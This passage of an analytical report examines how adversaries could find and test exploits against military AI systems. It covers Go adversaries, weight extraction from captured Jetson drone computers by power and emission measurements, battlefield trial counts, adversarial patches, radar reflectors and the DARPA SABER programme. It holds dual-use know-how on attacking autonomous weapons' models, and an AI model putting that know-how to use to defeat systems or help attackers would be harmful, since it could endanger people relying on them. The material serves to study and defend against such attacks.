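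Owners have no dependable defence yet. One way of training the controller to ignore small changes in its input nearly eliminated violations in the circular driving task, but controllers trained this way can perform much worse when nobody is attacking. Training against simulated attacks helped little in that task and made the corridor drone more vulnerable. Adding noise to the recordings before release sometimes weakened the attack, but sometimes made it up to 25 times stronger.

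An adversary who prepares an attack without queries still faces one main obstacle, which is the need to read and replace the victim's sensor data at every control step. On the wheeled robot, the researchers altered 130 numbers that the software had computed from the camera image and the robot's motion, and did not try to produce the same effect by changing what the camera saw. An adversary with this kind of access to a drone would already be inside its computer, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that such an intruder could also launch more destructive attacks.

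### Exact moves and general ideas in Go

Exploits that rely only on the adversary's behaviour avoid this obstacle, and the best evidence on how they transfer comes from Go. Wang and colleagues took the adversary that had learned to capture rings of KataGo's stones and played it, without further training, against two other programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

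These rates are far below the adversary's 97 percent win rate against KataGo, but they are high for a player that human amateurs can beat, because even the best humans almost never beat these programs in normal play. At these rates, the adversary would need about 48 games for a 95 percent chance of at least one win against Leela Zero, and about 84 against ELF OpenGo. The search on KataGo had taken a million games. If one win is enough, transfer could therefore reduce the number of games an adversary needs against the victim itself by a factor of more than 10,000, provided it has a public program resembling the victim.

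The Go expert on the team did much better, winning 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS server, after studying the adversary's games. The expert played without computer help, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional practically unbeatable. The expert also beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the exploit against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

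The expert's method is a short plan: lure the program into forming a ring, surround the ring, and make its capture certain before the program responds to the danger. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The plan doesn't specify exact moves, so if the program replies unexpectedly, the player can look for another move that serves the same purpose.

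The trained adversary lacks this freedom because it plans its moves by using KataGo's network to predict the replies, even when its opponent is Leela Zero. Many of those predictions are wrong, and it can't correct them during the game. Its network has also learned which positions lead to a capture against KataGo, and another program may escape from some of them. The contrast suggests that the programs share the flaw, but that much of the adversary's skill in exploiting it is specific to KataGo. A trained adversary's failure against a new victim is therefore weak evidence that the victim lacks the flaw.

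However, the gap between 6 percent and more than 90 percent exaggerates the human advantage. The expert's 15 games were against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo, the program on which the exploit was found. Wang and colleagues report that the expert beat Leela Zero, but they give no win rate. The expert was also a strong player who could manage the rest of the board, which the adversary does badly.

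Even versions of the same program can differ too much for an exploit to transfer. The finished ring adversary also beat a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did poorly against a much earlier one. An adversary that had learned to beat that early network did poorly against both later ones. A weak or outdated surrogate may have different flaws from the current victim, even if they share a developer and training method.

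A person can turn an exploit into a general plan only if they understand why it works. People could do this in Go because the adversary's games showed a recognisable tactic. The altered sensor readings in the attacks on cars, drones and Atari players consist of many small changes with no obvious meaning, so a person can't extract a plan from them and adapt it. How well such an attack transfers depends much more on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim.

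## Captured hardware and shared components

The victim's own computer is the closest stand-in for the victim, and an adversary can get one by recovering a machine that crashed or failed to explode. The queries used to train SEBA, the attack on camera-guided agents, would take more than 1,300 encounters with a flying drone, but a captured computer could process them on a workbench in about 11 hours. The adversary could also choose every input and repeat any query, which it can't do in the field.

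An adversary who captures a working computer has gray-box access to the network on it, and one who can also read the weights has white-box access and can copy the network. Copying matters most for exploits that take a whole engagement to test. A million engagements of 30 seconds each would take one captured computer almost a year, but 100 machines running copies of the network would finish in three and a half days.

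In both cases, the adversary has to supply the sensor input the victim would have received. Pictures of a decoy are enough to test whether a drone's software recognises it, but testing how the drone would fly around an obstacle requires a simulation that responds to each of the drone's commands. If the airframe also survived, the adversary can measure it to make that simulation more accurate.

### What each recovered item is worth

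| Recovered item | What the adversary gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | The types of sensor and the computing power | Any knowledge of how the machine decides |
| Stored terrain images | The planned route and the method of navigation | How the machine picks targets |
| Readable code | The types of target, and perhaps the network's design | Which inputs cause mistakes |
| A working computer | The output for any input the adversary can supply | Gradients and extra copies |
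| The weights | Gradients and as many copies as it wants | Proof that an exploit works outdoors |

The items in the first three rows don't let the adversary test anything, but they can shorten a later search by ruling out some candidates, such as decoys that resemble none of the drone's target types.

How much the weights help an adversary depends on the kind of exploit. They added little to the damage in RAND's test on photographs, but they probably help more in a search for strange behaviour, because they preserve odd reactions that a copy trained on recordings tends to lose.

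### What investigators found in Ukraine

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a small Russian attack drone used on the Sumy front. As Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, the agency said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Its Chinese-made computer contains a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for running neural networks on robots and other machines. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, so the agency assumed it also navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

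Later that month the agency took apart a larger attack drone, a Shahed-136 from the new MS series, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in Sumy Oblast. According to Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, it carried an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin and could select targets by comparing camera images with "downloaded models". The phrase could mean neural networks or stored pictures of targets. In August 2026 the agency found another Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, but Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2026), in *War&Sanctions*, wrote only that this "may indicate" the use of AI.

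A New York Times report by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes software found on a Russian Molniya drone. The drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. The officials said that its Nvidia chip had no encryption. Investigators could therefore see the terrain images on it and examine code that showed which types of target its developers had trained it to recognise.

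Some of the AI-guided drones that Russia was testing failed to explode and stayed intact. Officials showed reporters the remains of two, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained a Jetson Orin. Meduza (2026), in *NYT*, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. That drone flew in a group of about six. Investigators believe the drones were autonomous, but this too is based on indirect evidence, including the lack of antennas and of radio signals from the group.

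None of these accounts mentions a working copy of a drone's model, a bench test or an exploit built from one. Investigators could probably have extracted the weights, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board and they could read this one's memory. Ukraine would have good reason to keep such work secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

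According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there. Investigators can't tell from one crash whether this type of drone regularly fails to get around buildings, but with a working copy they could simulate the approach hundreds of times and find out.

### Recovering a network from a locked device

Even if the owner has encrypted the stored model, an adversary may be able to recover its weights by measuring the chip while it runs. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, so researchers can record many runs and work out statistically which weights best explain the variation. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) did this in *BarraCUDA* on two Jetson boards running an image classifier with millions of weights.

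| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time spent recording | 10 days | 1 day |

After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computing. At six minutes, five million weights would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on 1,000. Horvath and colleagues concluded that they lacked the resources to recover the full network, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

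For the older board, they also expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than the early ones. A later paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the same researchers, contradicts this. It simulated the measurements without noise and found that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, an 11-layer network, approximately recovering the second layer took 500 recordings, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

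Rounding is one reason. In the 16-bit number format these networks use, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 therefore gives 8, and an adversary who measures the sum can't tell which one the chip added. Deeper layers also receive less varied inputs, which makes the candidate weights harder to tell apart.

An approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than an exact one. For a small eight-layer network, 5,000 noise-free recordings gave a copy that classified images as accurately as the original, while exact recovery could take more than 150,000. For VGG-11, a copy as accurate as the original took 20,000 recordings. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough for full recovery. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer of the kind of network that Horvath and colleagues had attacked took more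 than ten million recordings. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device, which is a computer that runs its model locally, like the one on a drone.

An adversary may not need to recover every layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also tests partial copies, in which the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest on their own images. The more layers they recovered, the more often an attack prepared on the copy also fooled the original. *Kraken* (2026), another study of such measurements, notes that a subset of the weights is often enough for an adversary.

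Accuracy alone doesn't fully test such a copy. In VGG-11, the researchers couldn't recover some weights because the inputs to them were always zero. Those weights don't affect the model's output for ordinary images, but they might if an exploit relies on abnormal inputs, and the copy would then react differently from the original.

### How far encryption and self-destruction help

Encrypting the model protects the stored file, but the drone has to decrypt it to fly. If a captured drone's computer is intact and can start up without outside help, an adversary can query the model on a bench without reading its weights. The owner can prevent this by loading the key just before launch and keeping it only in memory that is erased when the power is lost.

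Some chips also contain a secure enclave, a protected area that software elsewhere on the chip can't read. According to *MirageNet* (2026), most of a model's data has to stay outside the enclave for speed, so the owner has to encrypt or disguise any weights stored outside it. Shielding the chip or shuffling the order of its calculations makes measurement harder. But Horvath and colleagues warn that some of these countermeasures slow the chip down, which is a problem for a machine that has to react in real time. Nvidia responded to their results by recommending its guidelines for preventing physical access, which an owner can hardly follow once a drone has come down in enemy territory.

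Such an owner can instead try to make the drone destroy itself. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone, with automatic guidance for the last stage of its flight, that Ukrainian electronic warfare brought down in the Kherson region. The drone carried a charge meant to blow it up when it fell, but the operator had forgotten to arm the charge. When losses are frequent, even a reliable charge only delays a capture. If the charge works 95 percent of the time and each failure leaves a usable computer, the enemy has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one within 59 losses.

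### Components that anyone can buy or download

An adversary can buy some of the parts used in a fielded system. Kramer reports that a Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and that Nvidia describes it as a product for students, developers and start-ups. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found nine entries for Nvidia parts, across seven types of Russian weapon, in Ukraine's public database of recovered components. Horvath and colleagues' method requires practice on an identical board, so a captured computer is easier to study if the same model is on general sale. But two weapons with the same module may run entirely different networks, so a weakness in one may not exist in the other.

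Shared software is more useful to an adversary. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a system built on YOLO, an open-source family of networks that find objects in images. Anyone can download these networks. Developers often start from a version already trained on everyday photographs and train it further on their own images. An adversary who guesses which version they used can start from the same weights.

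RAND's test probably understates how much shared components help an adversary. In that test, knowing the network's design added little to the damage, but the adversary had to train its own weights from scratch. The partial copies that Qaiss and colleagues made suggest that sharing actual weights helps considerably more. If a drone's developers had left the early layers of a public network almost unchanged, an adversary could use the public version of those layers instead of training its own.

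The adversary would still have to know which public network to download. The published accounts of the V2U, the Shahed and the Molniya identify the computer but not the network it runs. Without a captured unit, an adversary could prepare attacks on several popular networks and keep those that work on all of them, but it would then need real encounters to test them on the drone.

### Replacing a model after a loss

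An owner who suspects that an enemy has its model can switch to another. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this defence using spare models, each trained on a separate part of the owner's data. The table shows how accurate the model in use remained under attack.

| Model in service | Does the adversary have its weights? | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | No | 18% |
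| One model trained on all the data | Yes | 8% |
| One of three models, each trained on a third of the data | No | 10–12% |

Splitting the data lowers the owner's accuracy under attack by six to eight points for as long as the weights stay secret. After a theft, switching to a shelved model gives only two to four points more accuracy than continuing with the stolen one. If the shelved models average 11 percent accuracy, splitting is worthwhile only when theft is more than 70 percent likely, even if the owner notices every theft and switches at once. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that shelving may make sense only when an attack with the weights is very likely. They were considering surveillance software, which an enemy would have to steal. A force that sends its models into enemy territory on drones is much more likely to lose them.

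Training the replacement on all the data would avoid the weakness of the shelved models, but it might not stop the attack. The stolen model would then be a surrogate with the same design and training data as its replacement. In RAND's test, attacks prepared on such a surrogate did almost as much damage as attacks prepared with the target's own weights. The owner would have to make the replacement differ more from the stolen model or, if the owner has seen the exploit, train the replacement against it. KataGo's developer trained it against the original ring adversary, and this defense worked until researchers trained new adversaries.

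Zhang and colleagues also tried shuffling the pixels of each image before the classifier received it. This made attacks much less effective, whatever the adversary knew about the model, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent. Shuffling would also give little protection after a capture, because the captured computer would contain the shuffling step too.

A replacement helps only if it arrives in time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an armed force needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck and on how often someone checks. Noticing is harder for owners of one-way attack drones, who lose every drone they launch and seldom learn which ones the enemy recovered intact. They could instead install a new model on a schedule, in each batch before launch. If they did so every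 month, an adversary that spent ten days recording a chip's emissions would have less than three weeks left to recover the network, find an exploit and use it. An adversary with an unencrypted chip, like the one investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia, could start searching for an exploit almost at once.

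## What a battlefield adversary can observe and try

An adversary that hasn't captured a working machine has to learn from whatever encounters the enemy's operations provide, and few of these count as trials. In a trial, the adversary tries a tactic, sees how the machine responds and learns whether the tactic worked. Hundreds of enemy sorties, each a flight by one machine, can yield only a few trials if most happen out of sight or end without a clear result.

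### From sorties to trials

The number of trials an adversary gets depends on how many sorties its enemy flies, what share of them it observes, how often it learns the result of a sortie it observed, and how many of those sorties used the same software version.

Suppose a military flies 400 sorties with one type of autonomous drone, and its adversary tries some tactic against every sortie. The adversary observes a quarter of the sorties and learns the result in half of those. If the drone's software never changes, the adversary gets 400 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 50 trials with known results. These numbers are invented, and the true shares in a war could be much higher or lower.

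Whether 50 trials are enough depends on how many tactics the adversary can choose from. If it picks at random from ten, only one of which works, and that one works 30 percent of the time, each trial has a 3 percent chance of success. Fifty trials then give a 78 percent chance of at least one success. If it picks from 1,000 tactics and again only one works, 30 percent of the time, each trial has a 0.03 percent chance of success, and 50 trials give a 1.5 percent chance of at least one.

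| Situation | Trials | Chance of a success, 10 tactics | Chance of a success, 1,000 tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner changes the software halfway | 25 per version | 53% | 0.7% |
| As in the example | 50 | 78% | 1.5% |
| Three allies with the same experience share results | 150 | 99% | 4.4% |
| The adversary observes every sortie and learns every result | 400 | over 99.9% | 11% |

Because the shares multiply, learning the result of every observed sortie would help as much as doubling the number of sorties. But with 1,000 tactics to try, even perfect information about all 400 sorties would probably not be enough. A 95 percent chance of success would take about 800 sorties with ten tactics and about 80,000 with 1,000. At eight sorties per trial, a search as long as the one that found the ring exploit in Go would take eight million sorties.

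The adversary also can't try every tactic on every sortie. If it doesn't know when or where a drone will arrive, it can only use measures it can leave in place, such as paint, netting and decoys. Tactics that respond to the drone's movements require early warning and someone nearby to carry them out.

### Why a miss is hard to interpret

These calculations assume that a useless tactic never appears to work. In combat it often does, because drones miss for many reasons. The cause may be wind or fog, jammed navigation, a failed motor, or a mistake by a human operator who had taken over. The adversary may not know whether the drone was flying itself. In the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to infer this partly from the lack of antennas and radio signals.

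Suppose 30 percent of the drones attacking an adversary miss for ordinary reasons. The adversary has ten tactics, and one of them makes 30 percent of the remaining drones miss as well, which raises the total to 51 percent. If the adversary tries a tactic at random and the drone misses, the chance that the tactic is the effective one rises from 10 percent to only 16 percent. A second miss with the same tactic raises it to 24 percent.

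The adversary needs about 42 trials with the tactic and 42 without it to tell a miss rate of 51 percent from one of 30 percent, by the earlier standard of twice the typical error. The 50 trials in the example are too few for even one such comparison, let alone ten. An adversary that already knows the ordinary miss rate from other sorties could use them to test one tactic.

More trials don't help if something else changes along with the tactic. If an armed force puts up a new kind of netting in a foggy week, drones will miss more often because of the fog, and the netting will look effective. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by choosing at random which targets get the netting, so that fog affects both groups equally. But a commander may be reluctant to leave half the targets without a measure that seems to work.

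The sorties that an adversary hears about may also be a biased sample. Suppose 60 of 100 drones hit and 40 miss. The adversary learns of every hit because its own troops report the damage, but it finds only half of the misses. Its records then show 60 hits and 20 misses, a miss rate of 25 percent instead of 40. This bias matters less if the adversary is only comparing tactics, unless a tactic also affects the share of misses that the adversary finds. For example, a tactic that sends drones far off course could look useless because nobody finds the wrecks.

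An adversary can probably learn more from each encounter by testing decoys than by testing ways of hiding. If a drone turns away from a truck and dives into a wooden copy of it, the drone has almost certainly mistaken the copy for a target. The result is less clear when a drone flies past a camouflaged truck, because it may have failed to recognise the truck or may have been heading somewhere else.

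The drone's owner has a similar problem. If one-way drones stop hitting their targets, the owner has to work out whether the cause is an exploit, better jamming or a bad batch of motors. Zhang and colleagues point to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, where it was important to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and field a replacement. They write that an attack on an AI system works only once if the owner discovers it, because it is easy to train the system against a known example, but that attacks designed to hide something are hard to notice.

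An adversary can probably use some exploits more than once, since close variants of known exploits still beat KataGo after its owner had trained it against them. But finding some of those variants took hundreds of thousands more games, which a battlefield adversary wouldn't get to play.

### What increases the number of trials

Mass use of identical machines helps the adversary most. Ten thousand sorties, with the same shares as in the example, would yield 1,250 trials. The adversary would then be nearly certain to succeed with a list of ten tactics, and would have about a 31 percent chance with a list of 1,000. To pool these trials, its units have to share their results before the machines are updated.

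Cheap decoys let the adversary try several things in one sortie. If a drone flies over five different decoys and attacks one, the adversary learns which it prefers. If the drone was equally likely to attack any of the five, this gives about 2.3 bits of information, while a hit or a miss gives at most one bit. Decoys also work where the adversary has nothing valuable to lose, so it can put them where its observers and cameras are.

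Peacetime exercises give an adversary more to observe but little chance to test attacks. It may be able to record how a drone searches an area or how a group of drones divides its targets, but it can't place its own decoys on the enemy's training ground. Recordings of undisturbed behaviour may be of limited use, as they were in the attack on camera-guided agents. There may also be few of them, since even the American drone-swarm competition yielded only about ten engagements.

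Allies can pool their observations if they face the same machine. In the example, pooling among three allies would raise the chance of success with the short list from 78 to 99 percent. But an exporter may sell different software to different buyers, so the allies might combine trials on machines that look the same but react differently. Sharing also makes the owner more likely to learn of the exploit.

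### What a failed attempt costs

An adversary loses little from a failed attempt if it uses the tactic alongside its ordinary defences. If a drone ignores a decoy, the guns and jammers can still stop it, and the adversary has wasted little more than the time it took to set up the decoy.

But ordinary defences also reduce the number of useful trials. If they stop four in five drones before the tactic could make a difference, only ten of the 50 trials test it. With the short list, the chance of seeing a success then falls from 78 to 26 percent. The adversary could learn more by switching off those defences, but about 40 more drones would get through over the 50 trials.

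Testing a decoy in an empty field avoids this choice. The owner loses a drone, and the adversary loses at most a decoy. Testing whether a pattern hides a real vehicle risks the vehicle and its crew. A mock-up could replace the vehicle, but the adversary first has to establish that the drone attacks an unpatterned mock-up. Otherwise, if the drone ignores the patterned one, the adversary can't tell whether the pattern was the reason.

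A failed attempt can also reveal that the adversary is looking for exploits. If the other side's cameras record rows of strangely painted decoys, its engineers can add those images to the next round of training. The adversary then loses that tactic and may have to repeat its earlier trials on the new version.

### Training without a full view

Simulations show how well an adversary can learn when it can't see everything. Ma and colleagues trained adversaries against teams of agents in two chase games from OpenAI. The victims are a team of predators that try to touch their prey, and the adversary controls the prey, which are faster. The researchers tested teams of two or three predators against one to four prey. They hid information from the prey in three ways:

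- Under the uncertainty limit, each piece of information about the game can disappear at random, as it might with a noisy or blocked sensor.
- Under the distance limit, the prey can't see anything beyond a fixed range.
- Under the region limit, the prey can't see agents inside a forest, which appears in a different place in each game.

The adversary uses SUB-PLAY, which has a separate policy for each number of visible opponents and shares records between the policies. In one test with three predators, all three were visible on 65 percent of steps and none on 4 percent. In all five conditions where sharing was tested, the predators caught the prey less often when the policies shared records.

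The table shows how often three predators caught two prey. The scripted prey move at a fixed speed in one direction until they collide with something.

| What the prey can't see | Scripted prey | Ordinary victim-play | SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 25% of the information | 90% | 78% | 58% |
| A random 50% of the information | 92% | 73% | 58% |
| Anything beyond the shortest range tested | 94% | 73% | 56% |
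| Anything beyond the longest range tested | 92% | 67% | 59% |
| Anything in the forest | 84% | 72% | 49% |

Ma and colleagues also combined catches and collisions into one measure of the predators' performance. Across all team sizes, SUB-PLAY cut this measure to 52 percent of its level against scripted prey under the uncertainty limit, 56 percent under the distance limit and 59 percent under the region limit.

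In the same game, the attack still worked when the prey received no information about the predators, who caught them 64 percent of the time. The prey had mostly learned to run to the edge of the map at top speed and stay there, which they can partly do without information about the predators. Against predators that followed a simple script, this tactic got the prey caught slightly more often than scripted movement did, so it isn't simply a better way to play.

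Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the adversary's reward, which it still received, so the prey learned how well they were doing after every step of every training game. A battlefield adversary may have the opposite problem, since it can often film a drone's approach but not find out why the drone missed. The experiment suggests that knowing the results can make up for a poor view, but it doesn't test whether an adversary with a good view can manage without that feedback.

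A policy trained with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the information hidden also worked at the other two levels. An adversary might therefore not have to train a new policy when the weather changes how much it can see. Policies transferred less well to or from the extremes, where the prey saw everything or nothing.

SUB-PLAY limits what the adversary can observe but not how many games it can play against the victim. Its adversaries needed about 20,000 steps of training, compared with 700,000 for the predators. At 25 steps per game, the adversaries trained for about 800 games, which is very few by the standards of this research. The method also uses more games to test each updated policy, which it keeps only if it does better than the last one. In the hypothetical war, 800 engagements with known results would require 6,400 sorties against software that never changed. Ma and colleagues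 acknowledge that their method assumes repeated contact with the victim, and they plan to relax this assumption by learning from existing recordings.

### Printed patterns outdoors

An exploit that works in a computer may fail outdoors, and finding that out takes further trials. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this with adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to confuse a program that finds objects in images. They imagined an enemy that wants to hide an important vehicle from American surveillance. They put patches on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and drove it through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet.

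The researchers gave the adversary every advantage in preparing the patches, including the weights of all three detection programs. When they inserted the patches into images digitally, the programs detected almost nothing. Printed patches were much less effective, but from about 100 feet they could still prevent a program from outlining the Jeep correctly, and in one case the program reported two objects instead of one. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly.

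Surveillance aircraft usually fly much higher than that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at such distances, so it could protect only a target that rarely moves. The adversary also can't choose the aircraft's viewing angle. The owner can make the attack harder by analysing each image at several sizes, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them.

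They also calculated that if a patch on a moving vehicle fooled the program in 99 percent of the frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, the program would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer between identifications.

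The test was also rough. Two of the programs had not trained on desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The test shows that patches can fail outdoors for simple physical reasons, but 100 feet is not a general limit, because a sharper camera or a larger patch would change it.

The height limit also matters less for attack drones, which fly close to their targets. But at 60 miles an hour, a drone covers the last 100 feet in just over a second. That may be too little time to change course, so a patch that works only at that range might not save the vehicle.

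An adversary can discover problems of this kind without meeting the enemy. It can print a patch, fly its own drone with a similar camera, and check from what height the pattern is still clear. It then needs real encounters only to learn how the enemy's software reacts to a pattern its camera can see.

### Radar, sound and several sensors at once

RAND looked at two other kinds of sensor. One was synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes that an aircraft collects in flight. Metal corner reflectors, which are cheap and easy to carry, appear as bright spots in these pictures. When the researchers simulated a one-foot-wide reflector in the middle of each vehicle, a detection program's score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors placed at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the program on pictures with reflectors,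 its score on such pictures rose to 56. The exploit would therefore work only until the program's owner noticed the bright spots, which are easy to see, and retrained the program.

In the third test, the adversary tried to stop a program from recognising who was speaking in intercepted radio messages. The sophisticated attack added static calculated to mislead a neural network but too faint for people to hear. The other attacks were ordinary changes to the recording.

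| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated static | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three ordinary changes did more damage than the calculated one. Reducing the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a digital recording) by just 10 percent made identification significantly worse, though people could not hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the calculated static was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that identify speakers. Against transcription programs, it could succeed every time when fed in digitally, but when the researchers transmitted the sound by radio, noise made it ineffective.

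Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the American military than academic research implies, and that cheaper ordinary methods often work better. They tested the second claim only for sound and did not compare the printed patches with camouflage nets or smoke. They also left out decoys and other deception, so their conclusions don't cover tactics that might be easier for an adversary to test.

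RAND also argues that a patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar, so a system that combines several sensors should be hard to deceive. The report includes no experiment on this and draws its lessons from an accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

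Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep a continuous record of each object and add every new reading to it, even if the object's label changes. The accident shows that extra sensors help only if the software combines their readings properly, but it doesn't show how much harder an attack becomes when the software does this.

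A rough calculation suggests that a second sensor could greatly increase the number of trials an adversary needs. Suppose the adversary has ten tactics against a drone's camera and ten against its radar, only one tactic on each list ever works, and each of those two works 30 percent of the time. If the drone fails only when both work at once, just one of the 100 combinations can succeed, and it does so 9 percent of the time. An adversary choosing combinations at random would then have a 0.09 percent chance of success per trial and a 4 percent chance over 50 trials, compared with 78 percent over 50 trials against a drone with only one sensor. The adversary could search the two lists separately if it could see how each sensor responded, but a drone's flight seldom reveals that. A cheap attack drone that relies on one camera lacks this protection.

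### What nobody has measured

Alhajjar (2022) takes a different view from RAND in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre. He argues that such attacks may be rare in everyday life but that military opponents will always have the time, energy and ability to develop them. He adds that armed forces most want to send robots into places the enemy controls, where the enemy can also arrange what the robots see.

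A force on its own ground can put up decoys and patterns wherever it likes, which answers part of RAND's objection that attackers can't get at the sensors. But having the time and ability to do this doesn't produce encounters with the system it wants to fool. Alhajjar's examples, such as pieces of tape that make a car swerve into the wrong lane, come from researchers who could test an attack as often as they needed to. He doesn't estimate how many attempts an enemy would need or get.

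According to *SABER*, from the American military research agency DARPA, researchers have tested attacks on AI mostly in simulations or under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a two-year programme to build a team that attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work has concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings, which an enemy could also attack.

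DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the programme's exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably means that the attackers know almost nothing about the system. The attackers will have to deal with several sensors at once. DARPA will judge their effectiveness partly by how much computing they use and how far they degrade both the machine and its human supervisor's decisions. They can learn from the assessments of earlier exercises but won't exchange information with the defending team.

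These conditions are harder for the attackers than a laboratory's but much easier than a war's. The attackers get general information about the system in advance, and DARPA may give them a surrogate to practise on. The plan Bastian described has four exercises with ground vehicles over nine months, each lasting at least seven days. If the attackers made ten attempts a day, they would have at least 280 in total and would probably know the result of nearly all of them, whereas the hypothetical adversary with 400 enemy sorties got 50.

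DARPA expected to begin SABER in November 2025, but it awarded at least two of the contracts later, on 1 February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and BidPulsar, a website that tracks government contracts, lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

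The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar period for exercises with drones. Counting from February, the ground vehicle exercises would run from about June 2026 to early 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results so far. Participants need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything, so the public may never see how success depended on access.
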